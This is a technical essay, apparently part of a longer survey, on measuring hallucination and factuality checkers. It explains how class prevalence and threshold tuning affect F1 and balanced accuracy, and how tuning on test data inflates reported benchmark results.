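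Benchmarks that report balanced accuracy may hide how poorly F1 would distinguish the same checkers. *GauntletScore* gives the number of supported and unsupported claims in eleven datasets, along with the rates needed to calculate F1. On AggreFact-CNN, which has 501 supported and 57 unsupported claims, its full checker reached a balanced accuracy of 76.5 percent, while two of the models it combines reached 67.1 and 65.8 percent when used alone. F1 for "supported" reverses the order, at 0.951 for the full checker and 0.952 and 0.954 for the two models. Accepting every claim would give 0.946. The full checker caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims and the two models caught 21 and 19, but this difference hardly affects F1, which depends mostly on the 501 supported claims.

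On RAGTruth, where 92 percent of the claims are supported, all three had a lower F1 than the baseline of accepting every claim, which scores 0.96. The full checker scored 0.91 and each of the two models scored 0.95. Their balanced accuracies were between 86 and 88 percent, so they were clearly distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. The leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, so the developers had no reason to choose thresholds for F1. With thresholds tuned for F1, the checkers would probably have accepted more claims and caught fewer unsupported ones.

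A published F1, including an average, therefore needs the F1 from labelling everything positive, 2b / (1 + b), beside it. Lipton and colleagues consider two tasks with prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1, where labelling everything positive gives an average F1 of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the first task would raise the average to only 0.59, but on the second they would raise it to more than 0.8. Likewise, a method can raise its average F1 over several factuality datasets more by improving on those where the positive class is rare.

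### Thresholds for accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

The best threshold for calibrated scores depends on the measure. In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the threshold for a family of measures, including accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1.

For accuracy the threshold is 0.5, since the best label for each claim is simply the more probable one. For balanced accuracy it is the prevalence b. Each supported claim counts for more when supported claims are rare, and each unsupported claim counts for more when unsupported claims are rare. Accepting a claim helps on average if

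s / b > (1 − s) / (1 − b)

which simplifies to s > b. In other words, balanced accuracy favours accepting a claim only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim in the dataset.

The threshold that maximises F1 is F/2, where F is the highest achievable F1. Accepting everything gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the proportion of positives. F is therefore between 2b / (1 + b) and 1, which puts the threshold between b / (1 + b) and 0.5.

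| Measure to maximise | Best threshold | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| F1 | F/2 | 0.09 to 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.5 |

When 90 percent of the claims in a dataset are supported, the threshold that maximises F1 is at most 0.5, while the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy is 0.9. A claim with a 60 percent chance of being supported is therefore accepted if the threshold is tuned for F1 but rejected if it is tuned for balanced accuracy.

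A small example from Puthiya Parambath and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can cost. It has three groups of examples, here treated as claims. The first holds 65 percent of the claims, each with a 70 percent chance of being supported. The second holds 30 percent, with a 40 percent chance, and the third holds 5 percent, with a 15 percent chance. The prevalence is about 0.58. The expected results are:

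| Groups accepted | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.738 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| First and second | 0.750 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| All three | 0.736 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

F1 is highest when the checker accepts the second group, even though only 40 percent of the group's claims are supported, because that share is just above half the F1 score of 0.750, or 0.375. Accepting the group raises F1 by about one point and lowers balanced accuracy by about eleven points.

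Treating "unsupported" as the positive class moves the threshold in the opposite direction. The checker then flags a claim when its chance of being unsupported is above half the best F1 for that class. If the best F1 is 0.5, it flags any claim with more than a 25 percent chance of being unsupported, so a claim needs at least a 75 percent chance of being supported to pass. The claim with a 60 percent chance would fail. For calibrated scores, the probability of support required to pass is at most 0.5 when maximising F1 for "supported" and at least 0.5 when maximising F1 for "unsupported".

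*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves the result for balanced accuracy without using probabilities of being positive. The best rule is to accept an example if its features are at least as common among positives as among negatives, regardless of prevalence. The F1 rule, written in the same form, is lenient when most claims are supported. At b = 0.9, rejecting claims with a given score improves F1 only if that score is at least nine times as common among unsupported claims as among supported ones.

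Measurements agree with the theory for balanced accuracy. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) varied the threshold of TabPFN, a model that classifies rows of a table. On the dataset it shows, balanced accuracy peaked at a threshold close to the share of positives, whether that share was set to 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent.

### How F1 changes with prevalence

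Prevalence affects F1 even if the threshold stays where it is and the scorer handles each class exactly as before. In a dataset of n claims, the number of true positives is b · TPR · n, the number of false positives is (1 − b) · FPR · n, and the number of supported claims is bn. Putting these into the definition of F1 and cancelling n gives

F1 = 2b · TPR / (b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR + b)

Suppose a checker accepts 80 percent of supported claims and 20 percent of unsupported ones, whatever the dataset:

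| Prevalence b | F1 | F1 for accepting everything | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The checker's F1 doubles between the first row and the last, although it separates the classes no better. Its highest F1 is also the only one below the baseline. F1 rises because there are fewer false positives for each true positive. At b = 0.1 there are nine unsupported claims for each supported one, so a false positive rate of 20 percent produces more false positives than true positives. At b = 0.9 there is one unsupported claim for every nine supported ones, so the same rate has little effect on F1.

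Prevalence can also change which of two checkers has the better F1. On answers that Liu and colleagues checked against a source text, the decision model pplx and the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7 percent. But pplx missed 31.5 percent of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of the others, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9 percent and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent. About 35 percent of the answers were hallucinated. With "hallucinated" as the positive class, those rates give pplx an F1 of 0.79 and gpt-6-sol 0.76.

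If only 10 percent of the answers were hallucinated and the error rates stayed the same, the formula would give an F1 of 0.69 for pplx and 0.42 for gpt-6-sol. At 80 percent, gpt-6-sol would have the higher F1, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for pplx. Error rates may change with the data, but even if they don't, a ranking by F1 holds only for datasets with a similar proportion of hallucinated answers.

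Some researchers remove this effect by calculating F1 as if every dataset had the same prevalence. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal features, replaces the actual ratio of negatives to positives with a chosen reference ratio. It calls the result "calibrated F1", which is unrelated to calibrated scores. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) gives an older version, 2TPR / (TPR + FPR + 1), which is the formula above with b set to 0.5. The checker in the table would get 0.80 on all three datasets. Recalculating F1 this way makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't change a threshold already chosen for the original prevalence.

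### The case for tuning the threshold

An F1 at an untuned threshold can be even less informative than a tuned one, because it may mostly reflect a badly placed cut-off. The usual default of 0.5 is a poor choice for many scorers. For example, the PageRank score described earlier would have an F1 close to zero for "supported" at that threshold. Even for calibrated scores, 0.5 is the best threshold for F1 only if the scorer is perfect or no claims have scores between F/2 and 0.5.

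Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every model. Part of the difference in errors between pplx and gpt-6-sol may therefore come from where 0.5 falls on each model's scale, and setting a separate threshold for each might bring their errors closer together. F1 at a shared default threshold can't distinguish the effect of threshold placement from a difference in how well the models detect hallucinations.

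Puthiya Parambath and colleagues built an artificial dataset called "Galaxy" to show the effect of placement. Its points lie on a plane in four clusters:

| Share of all points | Chance of being positive |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 90 percent |
| 88.9 percent | 0 |

Only about 2 percent of the points are positive. In a sample of 100,000 points, the best possible F1 was 67.5 percent. Half of that is about 34 percent, so the half-of-F1 rule accepts the two clusters whose points have a 90 percent chance of being positive and rejects the other two.

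The researchers trained several classifiers that separate the points with a straight line, including support vector machines and logistic regression. Some versions penalised missed positives more heavily than false alarms during training. Without threshold tuning, the best F1 was 58.0 percent, from a support vector machine trained with unequal penalties. Tuning the threshold raised that classifier's F1 to the maximum of 67.5 percent, and a version trained directly to optimise F1 also reached that maximum. Tuning shifted the dividing line without changing its direction, so the 9.5-point gain came entirely from the line's position.

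Logistic regression reached only 56.5 percent at best. Its dividing line had the wrong slope, and shifting the line couldn't fix that. Tuning the threshold helps much more when the scorer already ranks examples well. This is the main argument for comparing scorers at their best thresholds, since the remaining differences are more likely to come from the scorers themselves.

The gains on real data varied. On RCV1, a text collection with 101 labels, tuning raised the average F1 of ordinary logistic regression from 40.9 to 52.9 percent and that of an ordinary support vector machine from 46.6 to 54.2 percent. On Adult, a dataset with a single yes-or-no label, all the methods performed almost equally well.

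*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) found that expected calibration error on the validation data had no useful correlation with the gain in F1 from tuning the threshold, so it did not help predict when tuning would work. The study compared F1 with and without tuning in 540 runs on 45 imbalanced classification tasks, none of which it describes as factuality checking. A small neural network had the highest average calibration error, 0.086 compared with 0.012 to 0.027 for the other models, but gained the least from tuning.

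The half-of-F1 rule suggests why. A well-calibrated scorer with a best F1 of 0.4 has its best threshold at 0.2, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 can raise its F1 a lot. A badly calibrated scorer may gain little if most of its calibration errors are at scores far from any sensible threshold, where they don't affect the labels. The gain depends on how many examples score between the default threshold and the best one, which calibration error doesn't measure.

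Tuning on validation data can also slightly lower the test F1. When Puthiya Parambath and colleagues used support vector machines that allow curved boundaries, tuning lowered the average F1 from 68.9 to 68.3 percent on Scene, a dataset with six labels, and from 48.6 to 48.5 percent on Yeast, which has fourteen. The training sets had only 1,211 and 1,500 examples, and the researchers used a third of each to choose the threshold and the other settings.

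## Why F1 on the tuning data is too high

A threshold search picks the threshold with the highest F1 on one set of labelled examples. That F1 depends partly on how well the scorer separates the classes and partly on chance in which examples are in the set. The chance part doesn't carry over to new examples, so the threshold usually has a lower F1 on them.

### Three F1 scores for one scorer

An evaluator with a validation set and a test set can report three different F1 scores for the same scorer:

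| Name | Threshold chosen on | F1 computed on | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | validation set | validation set | too high |
| Held-out F1 | validation set | test set | none, if the test set played no part in any choice |
| Test-selected F1 | test set | test set | too high |

Validation F1 and test-selected F1 are both flawed because they are computed on the same labels used to choose the threshold. Held-out F1 is a fair estimate of what a user would get from the chosen threshold on new data of the same kind, unless anyone used the test set to choose the threshold, the prompt, the model or anything else. The *HalluScan* benchmark, for example, defines its F1 using a threshold from a separate validation split.

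An evaluator with unlimited labelled data could find the scorer's true best F1. Test-selected F1 is higher than this on average because its threshold partly fits chance features of the test set. Held-out F1 is lower on average because a threshold chosen on limited data is rarely the best one. A paper that reports both therefore gives a rough range for the best F1 the scorer can reach.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

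Suppose two thresholds both have a true F1 of 0.70, and that on a limited validation set each measured F1 misses this value by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The evaluator keeps whichever looks better. If the errors are independent, the kept score is below 0.70 only when both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. For normally distributed errors, the expected value of the higher score is

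0.70 + 0.03 / √π ≈ 0.717

Neither threshold has a true F1 above 0.70, so the extra 0.017 comes entirely from picking whichever one scored higher on the tuning data. With ten such thresholds, the expected best score would be about 0.746.

In practice, the errors in F1 at nearby thresholds are correlated. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 give the same label to nearly every claim, so the same lucky examples raise both F1 scores. If the two errors have a correlation of r, the excess shrinks to 0.03 × √((1 − r) / π), or about 0.005 when r is 0.9. Searching a hundred neighbouring thresholds therefore adds much less bias than searching a hundred independent ones.

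The ten-claim ranking from earlier is small enough that we can calculate the bias exactly. There are 252 ways to arrange five supported and five unsupported labels in a list of ten. If the scores carry no information, all 252 are equally likely, and the highest expected F1 on new claims is 0.667, from accepting every claim. But choosing the best threshold separately for each arrangement gives an average F1 of 0.721. In 36 of the 252 arrangements, or one in seven, the best F1 is at least 0.80, which is what the search found for the original ranking. An F1 of 0.80 on ten claims is therefore weak evidence that the scores carry any information.

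### How a few labels can move the threshold

Luck affects the position of the threshold as well as the F1. In the original ranking, accepting the top five claims gave the best F1. Now suppose another annotator labels the second claim "unsupported". Four supported claims remain, and the two leading options are:

- Top five: 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.667
- Top eight: 2 × 4 / (8 + 4) = 0.667

Changing one label produced a tie between thresholds of 0.855 and 0.480. If the annotator changes the fourth label instead, accepting the top two, five or eight examples gives the same F1 of 0.667, and the tied thresholds range from 0.945 to 0.480. F1 is often nearly flat around its peak, so a few examples can change the chosen threshold by a large amount.

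More validation data makes the choice of threshold more stable, but the number of examples in the rarer class matters more than the total. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built the AggreFact benchmark and sorted its summaries into six groups by news source and by the age of the summarisation system. The groups' validation sets have between 275 and 2,297 summaries, and the one for CNN/Daily Mail summaries by the newest systems has 459. About 10 percent of the test summaries in that group are unsupported. If the validation set has the same share, only 47 of its summaries are unsupported.

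Suppose a scorer catches 70 percent of unsupported summaries. Measured on 47 unsupported summaries, that figure has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points if all 459 summaries were unsupported. The threshold at which F1 for "supported" peaks therefore still depends on the scores that a few dozen unsupported summaries happen to get, even though F1 itself may look steady because most of the summaries are supported.

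Even these totals overstate how much data went into choosing each threshold. In their main comparison, Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset within each group, which splits the 459 summaries into sets of 200, 150, 75 and 34. The smallest validation set in the benchmark has 25 summaries, and the matching test set also has 25. The published balanced accuracies on that test set are consistent with 24 summaries in one class and one in the other, in which case a single summary determined half of each score.

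### Why the problem shrinks with more data

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) prove in *Optimizing F-Measures* that choosing the rule with the best measured F1 is consistent for simple families of rules, meaning that as the validation set grows, the true F1 of the chosen rule approaches the best that any rule in the family can achieve.

Thresholds on a fixed score form a very simple family of decision rules. A threshold can be set to accept or reject any one claim, but no threshold can accept a claim while rejecting another with a higher score. The family therefore has a VC dimension of 1, where the VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Because the rules are so limited, choosing among them can fit little of the noise in the data.

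The theorem also bounds the loss. For a family with VC dimension 1, n examples and a share b of positives, the chosen rule's true F1 is, with 95 percent probability, within

12r / (b − 4r), where r = √((ln 240 + ln(2en)) / n)

of the best possible. The bound applies only when r is less than b/4. That takes about 900 examples if half are positive but about 28,000 if a tenth are, which matches the point about rare classes.

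These numbers don't show how much data an evaluator needs, because the bound is very loose. With a million examples, half of them positive, it still allows a loss of about 0.11. The proof also assumes the scorer is fixed before the threshold search. Ye and colleagues note that their convergence rate doesn't strictly apply to the common method of training a probability model and then tuning its threshold.

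### Measured gaps in hallucination detection

The measured gaps can be far smaller than the bound. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested a detector in which a second language model, the observer, reads the source, the question and the finished answer. A simple classifier uses the observer's internal activations to estimate whether the answer contains a hallucination. The test set was 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, of which 34.9 percent contained hallucinations.

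They reported F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 because a threshold tuned on the test set would give "an upper bound". They found that such tuning would have raised F1 by between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the observer. Part of that gain may be real, since 0.5 need not be the ideal threshold, so luck probably accounts for less than the full amount. This was a favourable case, with more than 900 hallucinated answers and a fairly well calibrated score.

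The choice of weight when averaging two detectors' scores mattered more, though it looks unrelated to the threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged their detector's score with another detector's, and used the test set to pick the weight from 21 values. The chosen weight of 0.45 gave an F1 of 0.820, compared with 0.804 for equal weights. AUROC, which needs no threshold, changed by only 0.0004. Changing the weight mostly moved the scores up or down relative to the fixed cut-off of 0.5, so it worked much like tuning the threshold. When they chose the weight on a random half of the test set and measured F1 on the other half, the gain was 0.012 instead of 0.016, so most of it remained on examples not used to choose the weight.

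Other papers report test-selected F1 in their main results. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on source texts, some very long. For SelfCheckGPT and a fine-tuned model, the researchers chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the test set, because the share of hallucinated answers differed between the validation and test sets. They acknowledge that this may make the scores optimistic. The difference between the sets is a real difficulty, but a user with unlabelled answers could not choose a threshold this way.

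They also say that treating every method this way keeps the comparison fair. However, the other three methods were prompted judges that return only a verdict, so they had no threshold to tune. On TRIVIA+, this doesn't undermine the main finding, because the plain judge had the highest F1 even though only SelfCheckGPT was tuned on the test labels. The judge scored 0.694, compared with 0.675 for the better version of SelfCheckGPT. On Dolly, a smaller dataset, SelfCheckGPT scored higher, with 0.667 compared with 0.651 for the judge. That lead is about as large as the bias in the example with two thresholds, so the tuning alone could explain it.

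The same doubt applies to *InterpDetect*, whose description of the threshold search for RAGAS and TruLens mentions no separate tuning data. On answers by GPT-4.1 mini, RAGAS had an F1 of 76.2 percent and the paper's own detector had 75.4 percent. If the researchers tuned the RAGAS threshold on these same answers, the bias favored RAGAS over their own detector, and the 0.8-point lead could be luck.

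The drop can be much larger when the score being thresholded also depends on the validation data. In an extreme case from cough detection, described in *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) saw F1 fall from 82.0 percent on validation to 34.3 percent on test, mainly because their score measured distance from a reference built from the validation recordings.

### Using one validation set for several choices

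Evaluators often use the same validation set to choose a prompt, a model and a threshold, and each choice adds another chance to keep a lucky result. Suppose a team tries four prompts on each of five models, and all 20 combinations have a true F1 of 0.70. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best combination would score about 0.756 on average. The errors are not fully independent, because every combination is scored on the same examples. But switching models usually changes more judgments than moving to a neighbouring threshold, so choosing between models can add more bias than choosing a threshold.

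Rathmayr and colleagues also measured this effect. In 400 random splits of the test set, they picked the best of 84 combinations of blending weight and observer model on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's F1 was too high by 0.007 on average, and its AUROC by 0.002. This bias is small, but it covers only those 84 combinations, and by their own count the researchers had scored about 944 configurations on the same test set.

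Fitting a detector's weights and choosing its threshold on the same examples can also lead to a worse threshold. The fitted scores tend to separate those examples better than new ones, so a threshold that suits them may be too strict or too lenient on the test set. This is a risk for the detector in *Phantom Merge* whose weights and threshold came from the same examples.

The test result is still fair after this kind of reuse. Fabbri and colleagues trained one version of their scorer on each dataset's validation examples and chose the threshold on the same examples. This version averaged 79.5 percent balanced accuracy on the test sets, compared with 78.3 percent for a version trained on synthetic data. The first version's validation results would have been too optimistic to report, but its test result measures the scorer and threshold together, including any harm from the reuse.

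The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt and model on one part of the validation set, choose the threshold on a second part, and use the test set only for the final result. Fabbri and colleagues split their validation data in a similar way when they compared possible components for QAFactEval, their question-answering scorer. They chose thresholds on a random 80 percent of each dataset's validation examples and measured balanced accuracy on the remaining 20 percent, so that the test set stayed untouched.

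The best combination of components reached 77.5 percent. Asking questions only about named entities, instead of noun phrases in general, lowered this to 66.4 percent, a difference too large to be due to chance. Replacing the question-answering model with another gave 77.4 percent, a difference too small to favor either model. The 77.5 percent is the best of many results on the same held-out examples, so it could be slightly too high. The same combination reached 77.8 percent on the test set, which gives no sign that the earlier score was too high, although the test summaries may have been easier.

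### Cross-validation and bootstrap intervals

Splitting a small validation set leaves very few examples for each choice. Cross-validation, which *HALT-RAG* used to train and score its models, makes fuller use of the data. It also covers the threshold if the evaluator chooses a new one in each round without using the examples set aside for scoring.

The ten-claim ranking shows how much difference this can make. Leave out one claim at a time, find the best threshold on the other nine, and use it to label the missing claim. Leaving out the sixth or the seventh claim moves the threshold down to 0.480, and the checker then wrongly accepts the claim. In the other eight rounds the threshold stays close to 0.855. The ten labels contain four true positives, three false positives and one false negative:

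F1 = 8 / (8 + 3 + 1) = 0.667

Choosing the threshold on all ten claims gave an F1 of 0.80, but leaving out one claim at a time gave 0.667, which is no better than accepting every claim. Leaving out single claims is a harsh test on such a small set, because removing an unsupported claim can make a lower threshold look better, and that threshold then wrongly accepts the removed claim. A realistic validation set would show a smaller drop.

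Cross-validation protects only the steps that the evaluator repeats in every round. If the evaluator picks the prompt on all the data beforehand, that choice has already used the labels of the held-out examples. Nested cross-validation avoids this by running the whole selection process, including its own inner cross-validation, on each round's tuning data. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), on hallucinations in diffusion language models, follows the same principle by fitting its preprocessing separately within each of five training folds.

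The researchers also shuffled the labels and confirmed that detection fell to chance. The same check works for a threshold search, but the chance level for a tuned F1 is the F1 from accepting every claim plus whatever the search gains by luck, rather than zero or 0.5. For the ten claims, that total was 0.721.

A held-out F1 needs a confidence interval, since the test set is a limited sample too. To compute one with the bootstrap, the evaluator draws examples at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original. The evaluator repeats this to make thousands of sets, computes F1 on each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

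If the threshold stays fixed throughout, this interval describes the uncertainty about that particular threshold. Evaluating the whole procedure, including the threshold search, also requires resampling the validation set. Each round then involves choosing a new threshold on the resampled validation set and applying it to the resampled test set. The resulting interval is usually wider because it accounts for how the threshold could change with a different validation set.

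When no separate test set exists, the evaluator can estimate the bias with the bootstrap. In each round, the evaluator chooses a threshold on a resampled set and computes F1 at that threshold on both the resampled set and the original data. The average difference estimates how much the search inflates F1, and the evaluator subtracts it from the original score. Taking the median F1 from repeated searches would not remove the bias, because each of those scores would also be a maximum inflated by chance.

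Published confidence intervals often don't account for how the configuration was selected. Rathmayr and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples but kept their selected configuration fixed, and they state that the intervals depend on that selection. They also warn that the intervals may be too narrow for GPT-4, where only 42 of 450 answers were hallucinated.

Confidence intervals can also be too narrow when several examples come from one source. The 800 test examples in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* come from 436 videos, so its bootstrap resamples whole videos instead of individual examples. Shared sources also matter when dividing data into validation and test sets. Tang and colleagues split some datasets by alternate rows, as Laban and colleagues had done. If a file lists several summaries of one article consecutively, this split puts the same article in both sets, making the test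 set less independent of the validation set than it appears.

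## What a separate threshold for each dataset adds to the results

A result can meet the last section's standards for honesty and still be one that most users can't achieve. When evaluators choose a separate threshold for each dataset, they assume that the user has labelled examples of the same kind as the test data. The gain from separate thresholds depends on the scorer. In the closest published comparison, they added 9.2 points of balanced accuracy to one scorer's average and 0.4 points to another's.

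### Why the best threshold differs between datasets

Tang and colleagues found that the average threshold chosen on validation data was higher for CNN/Daily Mail summaries than for XSum summaries. This was true for every scorer and for both old and new summarisation systems. They concluded that a single threshold for both datasets is a difficult compromise and may give poor results on at least one.

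They attribute this to a difference in how closely the two kinds of summary follow the article. XSum summaries restate the article in new words, so even a true one can be hard to match to the source and gets a fairly low score. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay closer to the article's wording, so even a small departure may be an error. Suppose a true XSum summary scores 0.5, while a CNN/Daily Mail summary that copies two sentences but gets one name wrong scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 would misclassify both.

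Results in *MiniCheck* fit this explanation. Three older scorers (DAE, SummaC-ZS and AlignScore) had balanced accuracies of 50.8, 51.1 and 52.4 percent on CNN/Daily Mail summaries when the threshold was the midpoint of each scorer's range. Tuning the thresholds on that dataset raised these to 58.6, 63.0 and 62.6 percent. The midpoint was probably so low for this kind of text that the scorers accepted almost everything.

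A separate threshold also adapts to how strict each dataset's annotators were. When Tang and colleagues merged nine datasets, they found 100 summaries that appeared in two datasets with opposite labels, 98 of them shared by FRANK and XSumFaith. A scorer gives such a summary the same score both times, so its judgments can match both labels only if the two datasets have separate thresholds. The researchers corrected these labels by hand, but annotators probably disagreed just as much about summaries that only one dataset contains.

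### The same scorers with and without tuning

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets. They include summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, answers from search engines, and Wikipedia claims with their cited sources. The main results use a fixed threshold at the midpoint of each scorer's range, because the developers wanted checkers that work without labelled data. For QAFactEval, whose scores run from 0 to 5, the midpoint is 2.5. For most of the others it is 0.5. An appendix repeats the test with a threshold tuned on each dataset's validation set. The averages, in percent balanced accuracy, are:

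| Scorer | Fixed midpoint | Per-dataset thresholds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 61.0 | 62.9 | +1.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 | +9.2 |
| DAE | 64.9 | 68.5 | +3.6 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 | +2.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 | +2.5 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | +1.8 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6 | 73.8 | +1.2 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | 73.7 | +1.0 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | +0.4 |

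The last three are the developers' own models. Among the six earlier scorers, SummaC-Conv moves from fifth place to second with tuned thresholds. It trails SummaC-ZS by 5.8 points at a threshold of 0.5 but leads by 0.9 after tuning. The two methods are closely related, but SummaC-ZS keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, while SummaC-Conv passes the full distribution of entailment scores through a small trained layer. That layer seems to have left SummaC-Conv's scores on a scale that 0.5 doesn't suit.

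Using a threshold of 0.5 lowered SummaC-Conv's score much more on some datasets than on others. On FactCheck-GPT, a dataset of short facts from language model answers, tuning the threshold raised the score from 53.4 to 74.3 percent. On REVEAL, which contains steps of models' reasoning, the score rose from 67.7 to 87.3 percent. On ClaimVerify, which contains search engine answers, it rose only from 70.9 to 71.3 percent. SummaC-Conv could therefore separate supported from unsupported claims on all three datasets, but a user with the threshold at 0.5 would have benefited on only two.

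Tuning also shrinks the lead of the new models. MiniCheck-FT5 is 4.3 points ahead of AlignScore with the threshold at the midpoint and 2.9 ahead with tuned thresholds. Its lead over SummaC-Conv drops from 12.6 points to 3.8. The paper describes the tuned results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. This description fits the top of the table, where the three MiniCheck models stay in front, but it fits the older scorers less well.

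Tuning the threshold for each dataset did little for the MiniCheck models. Across three models and ten datasets, it lowered 14 of the 30 results, each by less than a point. Nearly all of the models' average gain came from FactCheck-GPT and WiCE, the dataset of Wikipedia claims. On the other datasets, the midpoint was already about as good as any threshold a search could find, so the search mostly added noise.

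DAE, which checks the grammatical links between a summary's words one by one, has a much larger published drop, from 69.5 to 63.2 percent on MeetingBank, the dataset of council meetings. MeetingBank's validation set has 1,607 claims, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole reason. The drop is somewhat uncertain because the same row appears to contain a misprint. DAE's tuned result on LFQA, a dataset of long answers, is the same as the average given for the row, but the row's ten results have a different average.

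SummaC-Conv has the same problem in both tables. Its average over the nine datasets other than LFQA rises from 60.8 to 70.5 percent, so its large gain doesn't depend on the suspect figures. Leaving out LFQA reduces DAE's gain from 3.6 points to 2.5.

A newer comparison shows how tuning can decide a paper's headline. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, trained checkers on synthetic claims that require combining several facts from a document. They tested them on the same ten datasets plus RAGTruth, choosing each dataset's threshold to two decimal places, and gave results at a fixed 0.5 in an appendix. These are some of the averages, again in percent balanced accuracy:

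| Checker | Fixed 0.5 | Per-dataset thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (verdict only) | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| FactCG-FT5 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| FactCG-DBT | 75.6 | 77.2 |

The abstract of *FactCG* reports that its checker outperforms GPT-4o. FactCG-DBT leads by 1.3 points with thresholds tuned for each dataset, but trails by 0.3 points with a threshold of 0.5. FactCG-FT5 leads MiniCheck-FT5, which has the same underlying model, by 1.2 points with tuned thresholds, but this lead disappears at 0.5. The paper's significance test comparing FactCG-DBT with MiniCheck-FT5 also uses the tuned results. The gap between them is 1.7 points with tuned thresholds and 0.6 points at 0.5.

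More than a third of FactCG-FT5's total gain comes from CNN/Daily Mail summaries, where tuning raised its balanced accuracy from 62.8 to 69.8 percent. That test set has only 57 unsupported summaries, so each one that a checker catches adds 0.9 points to its balanced accuracy there.

Tuned results may also be harder to reproduce. *MiniCheck* reports a tuned balanced accuracy of 69.7 percent for SummaC-Conv on XSum, while *FactCG* reports 64.6. The two teams may have searched for the threshold differently or run the scorer with different settings. In *FactCG*, SummaC-Conv averages 69.8 percent, just behind SummaC-ZS at 70.0, so it no longer ranks second.

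### One threshold for several datasets

Besides the per-dataset thresholds of their main comparison, Tang and colleagues tested a single threshold for each scorer. For summaries by the newest systems in their benchmark, the balanced accuracies in percent were:

| Scorer | CNN/Daily Mail, per-dataset | CNN/Daily Mail, single | XSum, per-dataset | XSum, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
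| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 63.9 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 66.2 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 62.7 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, SummaC-Conv drops from first to last among the five trained scorers when it has only one threshold, and QuestEval takes first place. The thresholds probably don't explain the whole reversal, because the other four scorers all did better with one threshold than with several, which would be strange if only the thresholds had changed.

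The two settings also combine the data differently. The per-dataset setting computes balanced accuracy within each dataset and averages the results, weighted by dataset size, while the single-threshold setting pools the summaries and computes it once. ChatGPT (last row of the table) is prompted for a yes or a no and has no threshold, yet its balanced accuracy falls by 9.9 points. Pooling alone can therefore produce a change as large as SummaC-Conv's.

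One small dataset shows why the averages are fragile. The part of Polytope with summaries by the newest systems has 34 test summaries, and every published result on it is a multiple of 1/34. This is possible only if all 34 belong to one class, presumably "supported". "Balanced accuracy" is then the share of summaries labelled correctly, and a scorer that accepts everything gets 100 percent.

SummaC-ZS labelled 33 of the 34 summaries correctly, QAFactEval 11 and QuestEval 6. These summaries are only 6 percent of the test data, but they put SummaC-ZS ahead of QAFactEval in the per-dataset average, 63.3 to 61.6 percent. Without them, QAFactEval would lead 63.5 to 61.2 percent.

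The comparison is cleaner on XSum, where ChatGPT's yes-or-no result changes by only 0.1 points between the settings. Separate thresholds raised the scores of four of the trained scorers by 2.0 to 2.9 points and lowered SummaC-ZS's by 0.3, leaving the order of the five unchanged. The XSum results are probably a better guide than the CNN/Daily Mail columns to how much separate thresholds add when the datasets all contain the same kind of text.

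### Why separate thresholds can add more to F1

All of these comparisons use balanced accuracy. F1 can benefit more from separate thresholds, because its best threshold depends on class prevalence even when each class has the same score distribution in every dataset.

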